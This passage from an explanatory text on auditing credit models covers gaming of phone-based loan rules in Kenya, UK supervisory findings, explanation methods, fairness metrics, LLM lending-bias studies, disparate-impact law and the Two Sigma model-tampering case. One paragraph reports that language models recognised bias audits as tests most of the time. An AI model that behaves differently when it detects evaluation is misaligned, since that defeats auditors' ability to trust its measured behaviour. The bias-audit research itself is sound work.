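The same three researchers then created the incentive themselves, in an experiment described in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). The experiment was modeled on digital credit, in which a lender scores applicants by how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018. These lenders already had trouble with applicants gaming their rules. In a case Bloomberg reported in 2015, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out one lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

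The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app instead paid people according to a prediction of some personal characteristic, such as income or intelligence. Weekly payments were similar in size to a typical digital loan of about $4.80.

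Each week the app assigned every participant a challenge at random. In control weeks, the payment did not depend on phone use. In other weeks, the app rewarded a single behaviour, for example with 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants learned only the target, while others also saw the formula and a calculator showing what each extra call or text would earn.

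The researchers used the single-behaviour weeks to measure how hard each behaviour is to change, assuming that the burden grows with the square of the change. Under this assumption, a person who earns β cents per action changes the behaviour by β/*c*, where *c* is its estimated cost. For texts sent, *c* is about 0.035, so a reward of one cent per text should produce about 29 more texts a week. For outgoing calls, *c* is 0.48, which gives about two more calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, since someone else has to make them. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

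These differences between people cause much of the loss in accuracy. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the lender could subtract 29 from each total. But when some people send 60 extra and others send no extra, the total partly measures how good each person is at gaming.

An ordinary rule takes the weights that best predict the target from natural behaviour. The researchers' *strategy-robust* rule takes the weights that predict best after people have responded to them. With a single behaviour, it chooses α and β to minimise the average of

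[*y* − α − β(*x* + β/*c*)]²

where *y* is the right payment and *x* is the person's natural behaviour. For income, the ordinary rule added 0.63 cents per outgoing call and 0.07 cents per text received, and deducted 0.40 cents per text sent. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

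The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) between what each rule paid and what it should have paid, averaged over all targets.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reward for changing | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Researchers' forecast for a disclosed formula | $7.78 | $4.02 |

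When the formula was disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the reduction was 5% and could easily be due to chance. The robust rule did slightly worse when nobody had a reason to game, so a lender that doesn't face gaming would lose a little accuracy by using it. Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule at the same time limited the rise to 9.3%, or to about 11% relative to the robust rule's own error when secret.

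People who knew only the target were guessing at the rule, and 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against its incentives. Among those who saw the formula, 75% of the changes went in the rewarded direction, although only 17% did so by a statistically significant amount. This supports looking for changes in inputs that are easy to change soon after applicants learn a rule. It also means that clumsy attempts at gaming may leave no consistent pattern, even if they are common.

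The usual remedy when a model stops working is to retrain it. In simulations based on the experiment's Kenyan estimates, repeated retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, accuracy eventually fell below its level before any retraining. In a deliberately extreme artificial example, an ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and about 4,200 in use. Retraining alternated between two bad rules that each looked accurate on the latest data, so an auditor who read only the validation report after each refit would have missed the problem.

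### How far the Kenyan result carries

Real borrowers have to repay their loans and may be penalized for deceit. Neither applied to the participants, who were also invited by the app to try gaming the rule. The experiment therefore measures how well people can adapt to a rule, but provides little evidence of how many would lie to a lender. Phone use also explained under 3% of the variation in income, so most of the error in the table did not come from gaming.

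The researchers' model of behaviour was only partly right. It greatly overestimated the harm under the disclosed ordinary rule, forecasting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. The experiment also used preliminary cost estimates, and until January 2020 a calculation error slightly distorted the robust rules. By the researchers' measure, the median rule they tested still offered 90% of the improvement expected from the corrected one.

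Their estimates have changed between versions of the paper. The 2020 version reported a loss from disclosure of 23% for ordinary rules and about 8% for robust ones. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) reported 17% and 6%, and the 2025 version reported 23% and 9.3%. All three versions draw on the same participants. The standard error of the latest 23% is 5.9 percentage points, so the changes are within the statistical uncertainty, and the figures are best treated as approximate.

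An online appendix to the paper, dated August 2026, adds a check that matters for lending, where most people apply only once. The researchers re-estimated the costs using a single rewarded week per person and got almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.9987. But the costs range from 0.03 to more than 100 billion, so the correlation could be high even if estimates differed a good deal. In the full data, people who called themselves technically skilled found gaming about 9% easier, but the single-week estimates varied too much to confirm even the direction of this effect.

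A lender that can't run such an experiment could ask people what they would do. The researchers asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards, and the costs implied by their answers correlated with the measured costs at 0.30. Even these rough estimates removed most of the expected damage to the income rule, but they did not help the intelligence rule.

### What the UK supervisor found inside firms

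A supervisor can compare a bank's documents with each other, though it usually can't run experiments on the bank's customers. In 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) reviewed how firms govern machine-learning models. It presented its findings to 21 firms on 20 and 22 October, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). In a letter to ministers, Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank, said the participants were chief risk officers from some of the largest firms the PRA regulates.

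The slides from these meetings, the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe inventories that contradicted the firms' own policies. For example, a policy might class every machine-learning model as at least medium complexity while the inventory listed some as low. Firms often set the frequency of monitoring by a model's rank, so a model ranked too low can be monitored too rarely. This is one of the easiest divergences to find, since an auditor needs only the policy and the inventory.

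Firms generally told the supervisor that monitoring frequency depended on a model's rank, but their policies mostly set no numerical limits on performance. Without a limit set in advance, staff can decide after defaults rise from 4.0% to 5.4% that the increase was tolerable. The supervisor suggests measurable triggers for revalidation, and a fallback model or an off switch if performance collapses too quickly to repair.

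It also warned that checks every six months may be too rare for models that recalibrate themselves. Suppose the imaginary lender checks its defaults twice a year, and a fault begins the day after a check. By the next check, the lender has decided 60,000 more applications, but it has complete outcomes only for loans made before the fault. The damage may not show in full until the following check, after 120,000 applications. More frequent checks of defaults would shorten this delay by less than half, because the lender would still have to wait six months for outcomes. Replay and input monitoring would gain more from a shorter interval because they don't depend on outcomes.

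The supervisor's slides go too far in attributing deteriorating performance to poor testing during development. Poor testing is one cause, and the supervisor rightly points out that firms often test on clean data and then deploy in noisy or adversarial conditions. But no amount of testing in 2019 would have prepared a credit model for payment holidays that left no trace in credit records.

The slides do not give the number of firms or models with each problem, so they can't be used to estimate how common each problem is. Large firms with chief risk officers may also differ from a lender the size of the imaginary one. A gap in a monitoring policy shows that a firm could miss a divergence, but it doesn't show that any model had diverged.

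The Bank also held three broader roundtables on AI with banks and insurers in late 2025. Breeden and Woods reported that most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI. Firms also doubted that existing validation methods could cope with widespread generative and agentic AI, according to *UK financial services regulators approach to artificial intelligence in 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The two views are compatible, but the doubts about validation are more informative because firms have an obvious interest in arguing against new rules.

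### Explanation methods and correlated inputs

The supervisor warned most strongly about methods that rank a model's inputs by importance. Validators use them to check that a model relies on sensible inputs, and an auditor might use them to see whether it has started to rely on new ones. Bank staff had tried this earlier, when Jung and Bracke (2019) averaged the explanations for thousands of individual cases from a mortgage risk model. They found that a complex model and a simple one had similar main drivers, with exceptions such as the interest rate.

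The warning rests on a simulation by two members of the Bank's model review division, Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post that gives their own views. They generated 50,000 artificial cases with 50 inputs and an outcome that was a weighted sum of those inputs plus noise, so they knew each input's true importance. In one dataset the inputs were independent. In the other they were correlated, mostly weakly, with a median correlation of about 0.20. The researchers fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network to each dataset, and applied four methods:

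- SHAP, which uses Shapley values to share a prediction among the inputs
- LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case
- partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one input varies
- permutation importance, which shuffles one input and measures the loss of accuracy

They repeated this 500 times and compared each method's ranking with the true one, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement. With independent inputs, the scores were close to 1. With correlated inputs, the median score typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative scores. Inputs from the true top three sometimes dropped out of the top ten, while unimportant ones rose into it.

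The supervisor concluded that these methods are likely to mislead people about a model's behaviour, but the example on its slides suggests otherwise. For the linear regression, each method's top ten included eight or nine of the true top ten. For the neural network, each included only four, and all four methods picked the same ten inputs, one of which truly ranked 46th out of 50. If correlation between inputs had made the methods inaccurate, they should have failed on the linear regression too. More probably, the network had learned to use some inputs as stand-ins for others, and the methods described it fairly well. This single example doesn't settle the question for all 500 runs.

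An auditor wants to know what the model uses, but the simulation scored the methods on what actually drives the outcome. If the lender's model relies on loan size because people with higher incomes ask for larger loans, a chart that ranks loan size first is correct about the model. It is wrong only if someone reads it as showing what causes default. People read such charts that way, so the warning is still sound for anyone who has to explain a refusal to a customer.

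Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related inputs, such as everything about income and savings, and reporting the importance of the group. They note that versions of SHAP designed for correlated inputs exist but need a lot of computing and, in one case, a full map of causes. They also propose changing inputs and observing the output, as in the paired tests that auditors use to check rules. Correlation causes problems for this method too. If the auditor lowers an applicant's income to $15,000 but leaves the request at $50,000, the result is a kind of applicant that hardly ever appears in the model's training data.

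### What firms report about themselves

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, survey firms' use of AI every two years. The fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), was published on 26 October 2026 and put adoption at 86%, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). The 2024 figure was 75%, based on 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

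About 100 regulated firms completed the whole 2026 questionnaire, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Financial Times. If both surveys were random samples of about that size, the rise from 75% to 86% would have a margin of error of about ten points, so growth is likely but its size is uncertain. A low response rate could distort the figures further, because firms with weak controls have a reason not to reply.

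The answers about suppliers matter most to an auditor. Third parties provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important (also reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A firm in that position may be unable to replay a decision or identify which version of the model made it.

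Firms' own reports of how well they understand their AI systems are weak evidence. A firm may overstate its understanding because admitting gaps to a regulator is awkward, and a careful firm may report only partial understanding because it knows what it has not tested. In the Bank's 2024 survey, nearly half of the firms using AI reported only a partial understanding of it. Factual answers may also be unreliable, since the supervisor's review found that some firms had submitted inventories that contradicted their own policies. The Bank says it anonymises survey replies and groups them by sector, so outsiders can't check individual ones.

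Adoption figures are also a poor measure of how widely firms use decision models. A bank that uses a chatbot to summarise meetings counts as an AI user, while one that decides every loan with a conventional scorecard may not. In the 2026 survey, 80% of firms used AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy.

Surveys outside Britain have had different participants. CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, included financial authorities. The US interviews by Black and colleagues reached only 35 people, but the interviewers could ask follow-up questions about how compliance teams work. None of these surveys can show an auditor how often firms miss a divergence, because that would require an independent test of the firms' models.

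## Testing for unequal treatment of groups

An auditor who suspects bias usually starts by comparing groups of applicants. The auditor can measure differences between groups in several ways, and a model that passes one test can fail another.

### Measures that disagree

The simplest measure is the *ratio of approval rates*, which is the lower group approval rate divided by the higher one. The *four-fifths convention* treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. It comes from the US government's 1978 guidelines on hiring, and US credit law does not set it as a limit.

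A lender can meet the convention and still deny one group far more often than another. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023, US lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. Lenders denied Black applicants nearly three times as often, but if everyone else counts as approved, the ratio of the two groups' approval rates is 0.89, which meets the convention.

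Auditors compare *error rates* across groups, such as the share of good payers whom the lender refuses. They also check *calibration by group*, which means that people with the same estimated risk default equally often regardless of group. Finally, they look for gaps between groups that remain among financially similar applicants.

Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people apply for loans, and a model correctly estimates each person's risk of default as either 4% or 12%. Of the older people, 700 have the lower risk, compared with 500 of the younger ones. The lender approves everyone whose risk is below 8%.

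| Measure | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 70% | 50% |
| Good payers refused | 28% | 48% |
| Default rate at an estimated risk of 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Approval rate at an estimated risk of 4% | 100% | 100% |

The model is calibrated for both groups, and the lender treats people with the same risk identically. Yet it approves younger people at only 0.71 times the rate of older people, and it refuses a much larger share of the younger people who would repay. The lender could equalise the approval rates by accepting 200 younger people with a 12% risk, but that would break its own risk limit. It would also mean approving 55% of the younger people who go on to default, compared with 44% of the older ones.

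A model calibrated for each group mathematically cannot also have the same rates of wrong refusals and wrong approvals across groups, unless the groups default at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly. The policy's owner therefore has to choose which measure of equal treatment applies before an auditor can report a breach. In practice, selective labels narrow the choice, because the lender doesn't see whether refused applicants would have repaid and so cannot measure wrong refusals.

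### A ratio that falls from 0.84 to 0.72

At the imaginary lender, group A makes up 70% of applicants and group B 30%. At validation the lender approved 63% of A and 53% of B, a ratio of 0.84. A year later it approves 72% of A and 52% of B, and the ratio is 0.72. With 3,000 applicants from B each month, B's one-point fall could easily be chance, but A's nine-point rise is too large to be. The ratio has dropped below four-fifths because the lender approves more of A, so an auditor who looks only for new obstacles facing B may miss the main cause.

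Suppose replay shows that the running system matches the approved one. The lender has made one authorised change to its written policy, which now counts regular overtime as income. The auditor recalculates the approval rates, changing one element at a time. The table assumes that, at validation, the model estimated both groups' risks correctly and false incomes changed almost no decisions.

| Applicants and basis of the decision | Group A | Group B | Gap | Added to the gap |
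|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation month, old policy | 63% | 53% | 10 points | |
| Validation month, new policy | 64% | 53% | 11 points | 1 point, written policy |
| Later month, true incomes, risk corrected using outcomes | 66% | 54% | 12 points | 1 point, changed applicants |
| Later month, true incomes, model's own estimates | 67% | 52% | 15 points | 3 points, model error |
| Later month, stated incomes, model's own estimates | 72% | 52% | 20 points | 5 points, false incomes |

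A different order of steps would give somewhat different shares, as with any such split.

The last row comes from re-verification. Staff check the incomes of 400 randomly chosen borrowers from group A and rerun the model with the true figures. The model would have refused 28, or 7%. At that rate, it would have refused about 350 of the 5,040 loans approved in group A, or five points, with a margin of about two points either way. If nearly all 28 came through the same two brokers, and a similar check on group B finds nothing, the evidence points to those brokers. It does not show that members of group A are dishonest, and some borrowers may not know what income the broker entered.

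Model error is harder to measure. Suppose borrowers from group B with estimated default risks just under 8% default at a rate of only 6%. The model overstates their risk, and the lender has probably refused others in group B whose true risk was also under 8%. But the lender has no outcomes for the people it refused, so the 54% in the table is an extrapolation.

Each part of the gap calls for a different response. The system is following the policy when it applies the overtime rule, so the rule is not a divergence. The auditor should report its effect to the policy's owner, who can ask a lawyer whether the lender can justify it. The change in applicants is not a divergence either, but someone should check whether the lender's advertising has been reaching only one group.

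The model error is a fault in the lender's risk estimates that affects one group. Developers cannot recalibrate the estimates separately for each group, because the policy forbids using protected traits. They can instead look for a missing input, such as rent payment records, that would lower the estimated risk of safe borrowers in any group.

The false incomes are exploitation, and the brokers' files should go to fraud investigators. The lender could bring the ratio back to 0.8 by approving another 168 applicants from group B, but loans based on false incomes would continue. Stopping those loans would raise the ratio to 0.78, and also correcting the model would raise it to 0.82.

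### Similar applicants in a lender's records

An auditor with internal records can compare applicants who have the same income, debts and repayment history. US mortgage lenders must collect and report applicants' race, so researchers can make such comparisons nationally. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which racial gaps in mortgage denials remained after adjusting for credit score, income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. In the same analysis, confidential data from 2018 to 2021 showed that lenders gave the unexplained denial reason "other" more often to applicants of colour than to comparable White applicants, and gave insufficient collateral as the reason less often.

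A remaining gap may reflect something the lender saw and the researcher did not, such as savings or an unstable job. Adjusting for too much, on the other hand, can hide unequal treatment. If the imaginary lender's auditor compares only people with the same risk estimate, the gap will be zero whenever staff follow the 8% limit, even if the model overstates everyone's risk in group B. That comparison tests overrides well, but to test the model, the auditor has to compare people by the facts that go into it.

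Comparing predictions with repayments, as Coots and colleagues did, can also reveal miscalibration that a comparison of approval rates would miss.

### Matched applications

In a *matched test*, the auditor submits the same application twice with one trait changed. The standard analysis, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs that receive different decisions. Suppose the decisions differ in 20 of 400 pairs, with 15 going against group B and 5 against group A. If the system favoured neither group, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

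The choice of trait largely determines what the test can find. The imaginary lender's scorecard has no field for race, so changing an applicant's race cannot alter the estimate. But the scorecard might still contain a *proxy*, an input that stands in for a protected trait, as neighbourhood can for race.

Agarwal and colleagues tested language models for unequal treatment of groups. They took 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had denied in five US states, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. For each, they made a second version with the same finances but a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. They ran both versions through four small open models, using four prompts with each model, which gave 267,936 decisions.

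Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood versions more often than the matched ones. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of those versions and 34.0% of the matched ones. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in its decisions but gave different reasons for them. When it denied both versions of a New York application from a Hispanic neighbourhood, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the original versions and 7.7% of the matched ones. An applicant can do little with such a reason, and US rules require lenders to give specific ones. A model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for some minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history.

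Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. An instruction to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but asking the same model to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1 points. A general instruction to comply with anti-discrimination law widened Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

These gaps probably overstate what would happen in a real lending system. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage, which a careful lender would leave out, and omitted credit scores and savings. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that models with so little financial information may have relied more on the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood's relative income could also differ slightly within a pair, so race may not explain the whole effect. Lenders had denied every application in the study, so the results may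 not apply to stronger applicants. The study still gives lenders a good reason to keep neighbourhood demographics out of their prompts and to audit reasons as well as decisions.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses a more traditional design, borrowed from studies that send employers fictitious CVs. It uses 1,500 pairs of mortgage prompts. The prompts in each pair share features relevant to risk, including credit score and income, but one applicant has a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. A name is a more realistic cue than a percentage, but it may also suggest social class, so a difference in results between names may not be due to race alone.

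### Audits by outsiders

Outsiders can usually only query a model. Submitting false applications to a real lender might break the law, so researchers mostly test models through a vendor's public interface.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For lending, they combined 12 credit files with 40 pairs of names that signalled race and sex. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

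How informative a result like this is depends on the smallest effect the test could have detected. The researchers could rule out a rating advantage for Black applicants as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. For rankings of loan applicants, their test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the size they were looking for. When they planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings, the analysis reliably detected large ones, but not those as small as the effects in dispute.

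The order of the applicants affected rankings at least as much as their names did. The first applicant on a list gained an average of 0.11 places, more than the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two could be chance. The researchers also nearly reported a false reversal. In a test of different wordings, Black applicants at first appeared to lose 0.32 points, but the two groups had been given different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01. An auditor should therefore confirm that the groups' applications match before interpreting a gap.

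Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When one request contained identical applications under names of different races, the models tied them every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not show that they were hiding a preference. But the researchers could not learn from identical applications side by side how a model would treat applicants who differ. Requests with varied applications were much better disguised, and the models volunteered that these requests were bias tests only 2% of the time.

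This result is consistent with the large gaps that Agarwal and colleagues found. They tested much smaller models and stated a neighbourhood's minority share outright instead of hinting at race with a name. A lender should test the exact model, prompt and data fields that it uses, since a clean result for one combination is weak evidence about another.

### Guessing who belongs to which group

These comparisons all require the auditor to know each applicant's group. For personal loans, US rules generally restrict lenders from asking about race, so auditors estimate it from surnames and addresses. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, which gives odds of 3 to 2. If members of group B are also four times as likely as members of group A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds become 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. The calculation assumes that surname and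 neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, which may be untrue where families with the same name live close together.

Mistakes in these guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the auditor correctly identifies 80% of group B but wrongly places 10% of group A there. In the lender's later month, the apparent approval rates are 70.3% for A and 56.5% for B. The apparent ratio is then 0.80 instead of 0.72, so the lender just passes the four-fifths convention.

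The error can also go the other way. If the auditor misses the richer members of group B, who live in A's neighbourhoods and have 80% of their applications approved, the apparent ratio is 0.70. An auditor can correct for errors by asking a random sample of applicants to volunteer their group, then measuring how often the guesses are wrong. Using the probabilities directly, instead of assigning each person to one group, avoids an arbitrary cut-off but does not remove the bias caused by richer members of B living in A's neighbourhoods.

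### Checking after every decision

Approval rates are available immediately, unlike default rates, so a sequential test can quickly detect a growing gap between groups. The auditor can bet on approvals in the same way as on defaults. The auditor pairs each applicant from group B with a random applicant from group A and bets $1 against the claim that A's approval rate exceeds B's by at most ten percentage points, which was the gap at validation. The money grows by 18% when the lender approves the applicant from A and refuses the one from B. It shrinks by 22% in the opposite case and by 2% when both get the same decision.

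If the gap is still ten points, the chance of the money ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. With the lender's new gap of 20 points, the money passes $20 after about 280 pairs, which takes three days of applications from group B.

The ten-point baseline is an estimate with a margin of about two points, so betting against a gap of 12 points is safer, and it still takes only about 430 pairs. If the auditor monitors ten groups, each needs a target of $200 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The alarm would not show whether A's rate had risen or B's had fallen.

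### The search for a less discriminatory model

Under the legal theory of *disparate impact*, a lender's neutral practice can count as discrimination because of its effects, whatever the lender intended. The lender can defend the practice by showing a business need for it, but can still lose if a *less discriminatory alternative* would meet that need about as well.

Predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between equally accurate models, makes less discriminatory alternatives easier to find. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that such an alternative exists in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact. Plaintiffs have seldom been able to find it because they lack the firm's data, so the paper argues that the law should require firms to make a reasonable search.

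The imaginary lender might train 200 versions of its model and keep the 30 that predict defaults about as well as the current one. If the ratio of approval rates between groups ranges from 0.70 to 0.80 across those 30, the lender picks the model with the highest ratio. It then needs to test that model on new applications, because the best of 30 results is usually partly due to luck. Most published searches vary the settings within one type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* calls this a "vertical" search and adds a "horizontal" search across different types, using mortgage lending as its example.

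It is not obvious when such a search has gone far enough. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, conclude that no purely quantitative definition works and that courts would have to judge what is reasonable. They identify mathematical and computational limits on finding alternatives efficiently, but describe these limits as weak in a formal sense. In the lender's case, someone still has to decide whether a model that raises the ratio by 0.05 and adds ten defaults a month meets the business need "as well".

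Opponents object that the search makes lenders pay attention to race. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. Supporters can answer that the chosen model does not use an applicant's race as an input and applies the same criteria to everyone.

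Both arguments have some merit. Choosing a model by its group results is different from deciding an individual's application by race. But switching between equally accurate models turns some approvals into refusals, and the people refused could fairly ask why the lender switched. The objection is weaker when the search finds a mistake, such as the overstated risk in group B, because correcting it also makes the model more accurate.

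### US credit law after 2025 and 2026

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds that now include race, sex, religion, national origin and age. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to eliminate the use of disparate impact as far as possible. The bank supervisors then revised their fair lending examinations to match, according to *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Hinshaw.

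On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, removed disparate impact from it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The change took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that in August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing such claims.

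Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected trait, or deliberately use a neutral input as a substitute for one. Developers who add postcodes to a model to exclude a racial group break the law. If a model unintentionally learns the same pattern from past data, the federal credit rule no longer covers this. The lender's position is less certain if it discovers the pattern in an audit and keeps the model. A plaintiff could argue that the lender now uses the proxy on purpose, and the lender could reply that knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it.

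The dispute is mainly about the wording of the Act. The CFPB points out that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under housing and employment laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as making a home "unavailable". The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a trait, which the CFPB takes to mean intentional discrimination. The CFPB also argues that the threat of liability discourages new products and leads lenders to balance results by race, which could be unconstitutional.

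Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics replied that Congress knew the courts had used "on the basis of" when describing disparate impact in employment. They also cited a 1976 Senate report that left courts free to "look at the effects of a creditor's practices". Two appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act, and two others had assumed without deciding that the Act allows them. None of the four analysed the wording closely. Critics noted that the agency had given no examples of lenders practising racial balancing.

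The CFPB's textual argument is serious, but its answer on automated models is weak. Critics warned that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The agency responded that intentionally using proxies remains illegal, but this doesn't address cases where intent can't be proved. It also argued that Congress chose this result, which is true only if the agency's reading of the Act is right.

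Courts will ultimately decide whether that reading stands. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such lawsuit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Borrowers can also sue under the Act, and a judge need not accept the agency's interpretation.

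Lenders may still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and home improvement loans, allows such claims. The Act does not cover most of the imaginary lender's personal loans, but state law may. Massachusetts, for example, included disparate impact in its case against Earnest. Several lenders therefore asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' race to check their results. The agency did not forbid the practice, but it declined to give that confirmation, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over other laws.

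### British and EU law

Britain and the EU have kept the equivalent of disparate impact, which they call *indirect discrimination*. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a lender may not apply a neutral practice that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage unless it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim. Whether a model is proportionate depends partly on whether a less harmful one would work, so a record of having looked for alternatives would help the lender defend the model. The Act makes an exception for age, which financial firms may use if they base their assessment of risk on relevant and reliable information.

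EU directives of 2000 and 2004 impose similar tests for race and sex in the supply of services. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice applied the race directive to a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed its meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district. The court held that this could be discrimination even though it also affected residents who were not Roma. A lender that treats a whole neighbourhood as risky could face the same argument.

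Neither British nor EU law uses a fixed four-fifths threshold. Both treat ethnicity as sensitive data, which makes audits harder, but British data protection law allows firms to process it to monitor equality of treatment. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

If the imaginary lender operated in Britain and its ratio between two ethnic groups fell to 0.72, it would probably have to justify the model that overstates group B's risk. In the US, federal agencies would now look for evidence that the lender meant to disadvantage group B, while a state attorney general might still ask about the model's effect.

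## Documented failures and how they were found

Firms rarely publish accounts of how their decision models failed, so the best records come from regulators, courts and disclosures to investors. These records usually describe the dates and the harm more fully than the software, but they often show how somebody got from a first suspicion to the cause of the failure, which is the step the imaginary lender's auditor finds hardest.

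### Altered trading models at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that manages more than $60 billion, trades on forecasts from computer models. According to Reuters reporter Jonathan Stempel, it required each new model's predictions to complement those of existing models instead of duplicating them. If a fund combines ten models' forecasts with equal weight and one model is secretly a copy of another, the duplicated forecast gets 20% of the weight instead of 10%, and the fund bets more on it than its managers intended.

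*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Jian Wu, a modeller at the firm, secretly changed the parameters of models he had designed after the firm had approved them for trading. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's summary of its own case, *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), he altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. The altered models largely reproduced the forecasts of other models. As a result, the firm traded securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that departed from its intended strategies. It relied more heavily on Wu's models because it believed they were distinct, and it paid him $23.5 million in 2022.

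Prosecutors also allege that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. If so, comparing each running model with its approved version would have exposed the later changes but not this deception, because the approved versions had themselves been tested on misleading data. To detect it, an auditor would have had to repeat the validation on data Wu had not chosen.

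The parameters were in a database that modellers could edit directly. Staff had warned about this access in 2019, according to the order that settled the SEC's separate case against the firm in January 2025. In 2022 the firm began recording parameter changes in tickets, but nobody had to review them. Such a procedure records the changes that people choose to report, so it does little to expose someone hiding one. An auditor who hashed only the program code would also have missed the changes, since the parameters could change while the code stayed the same.

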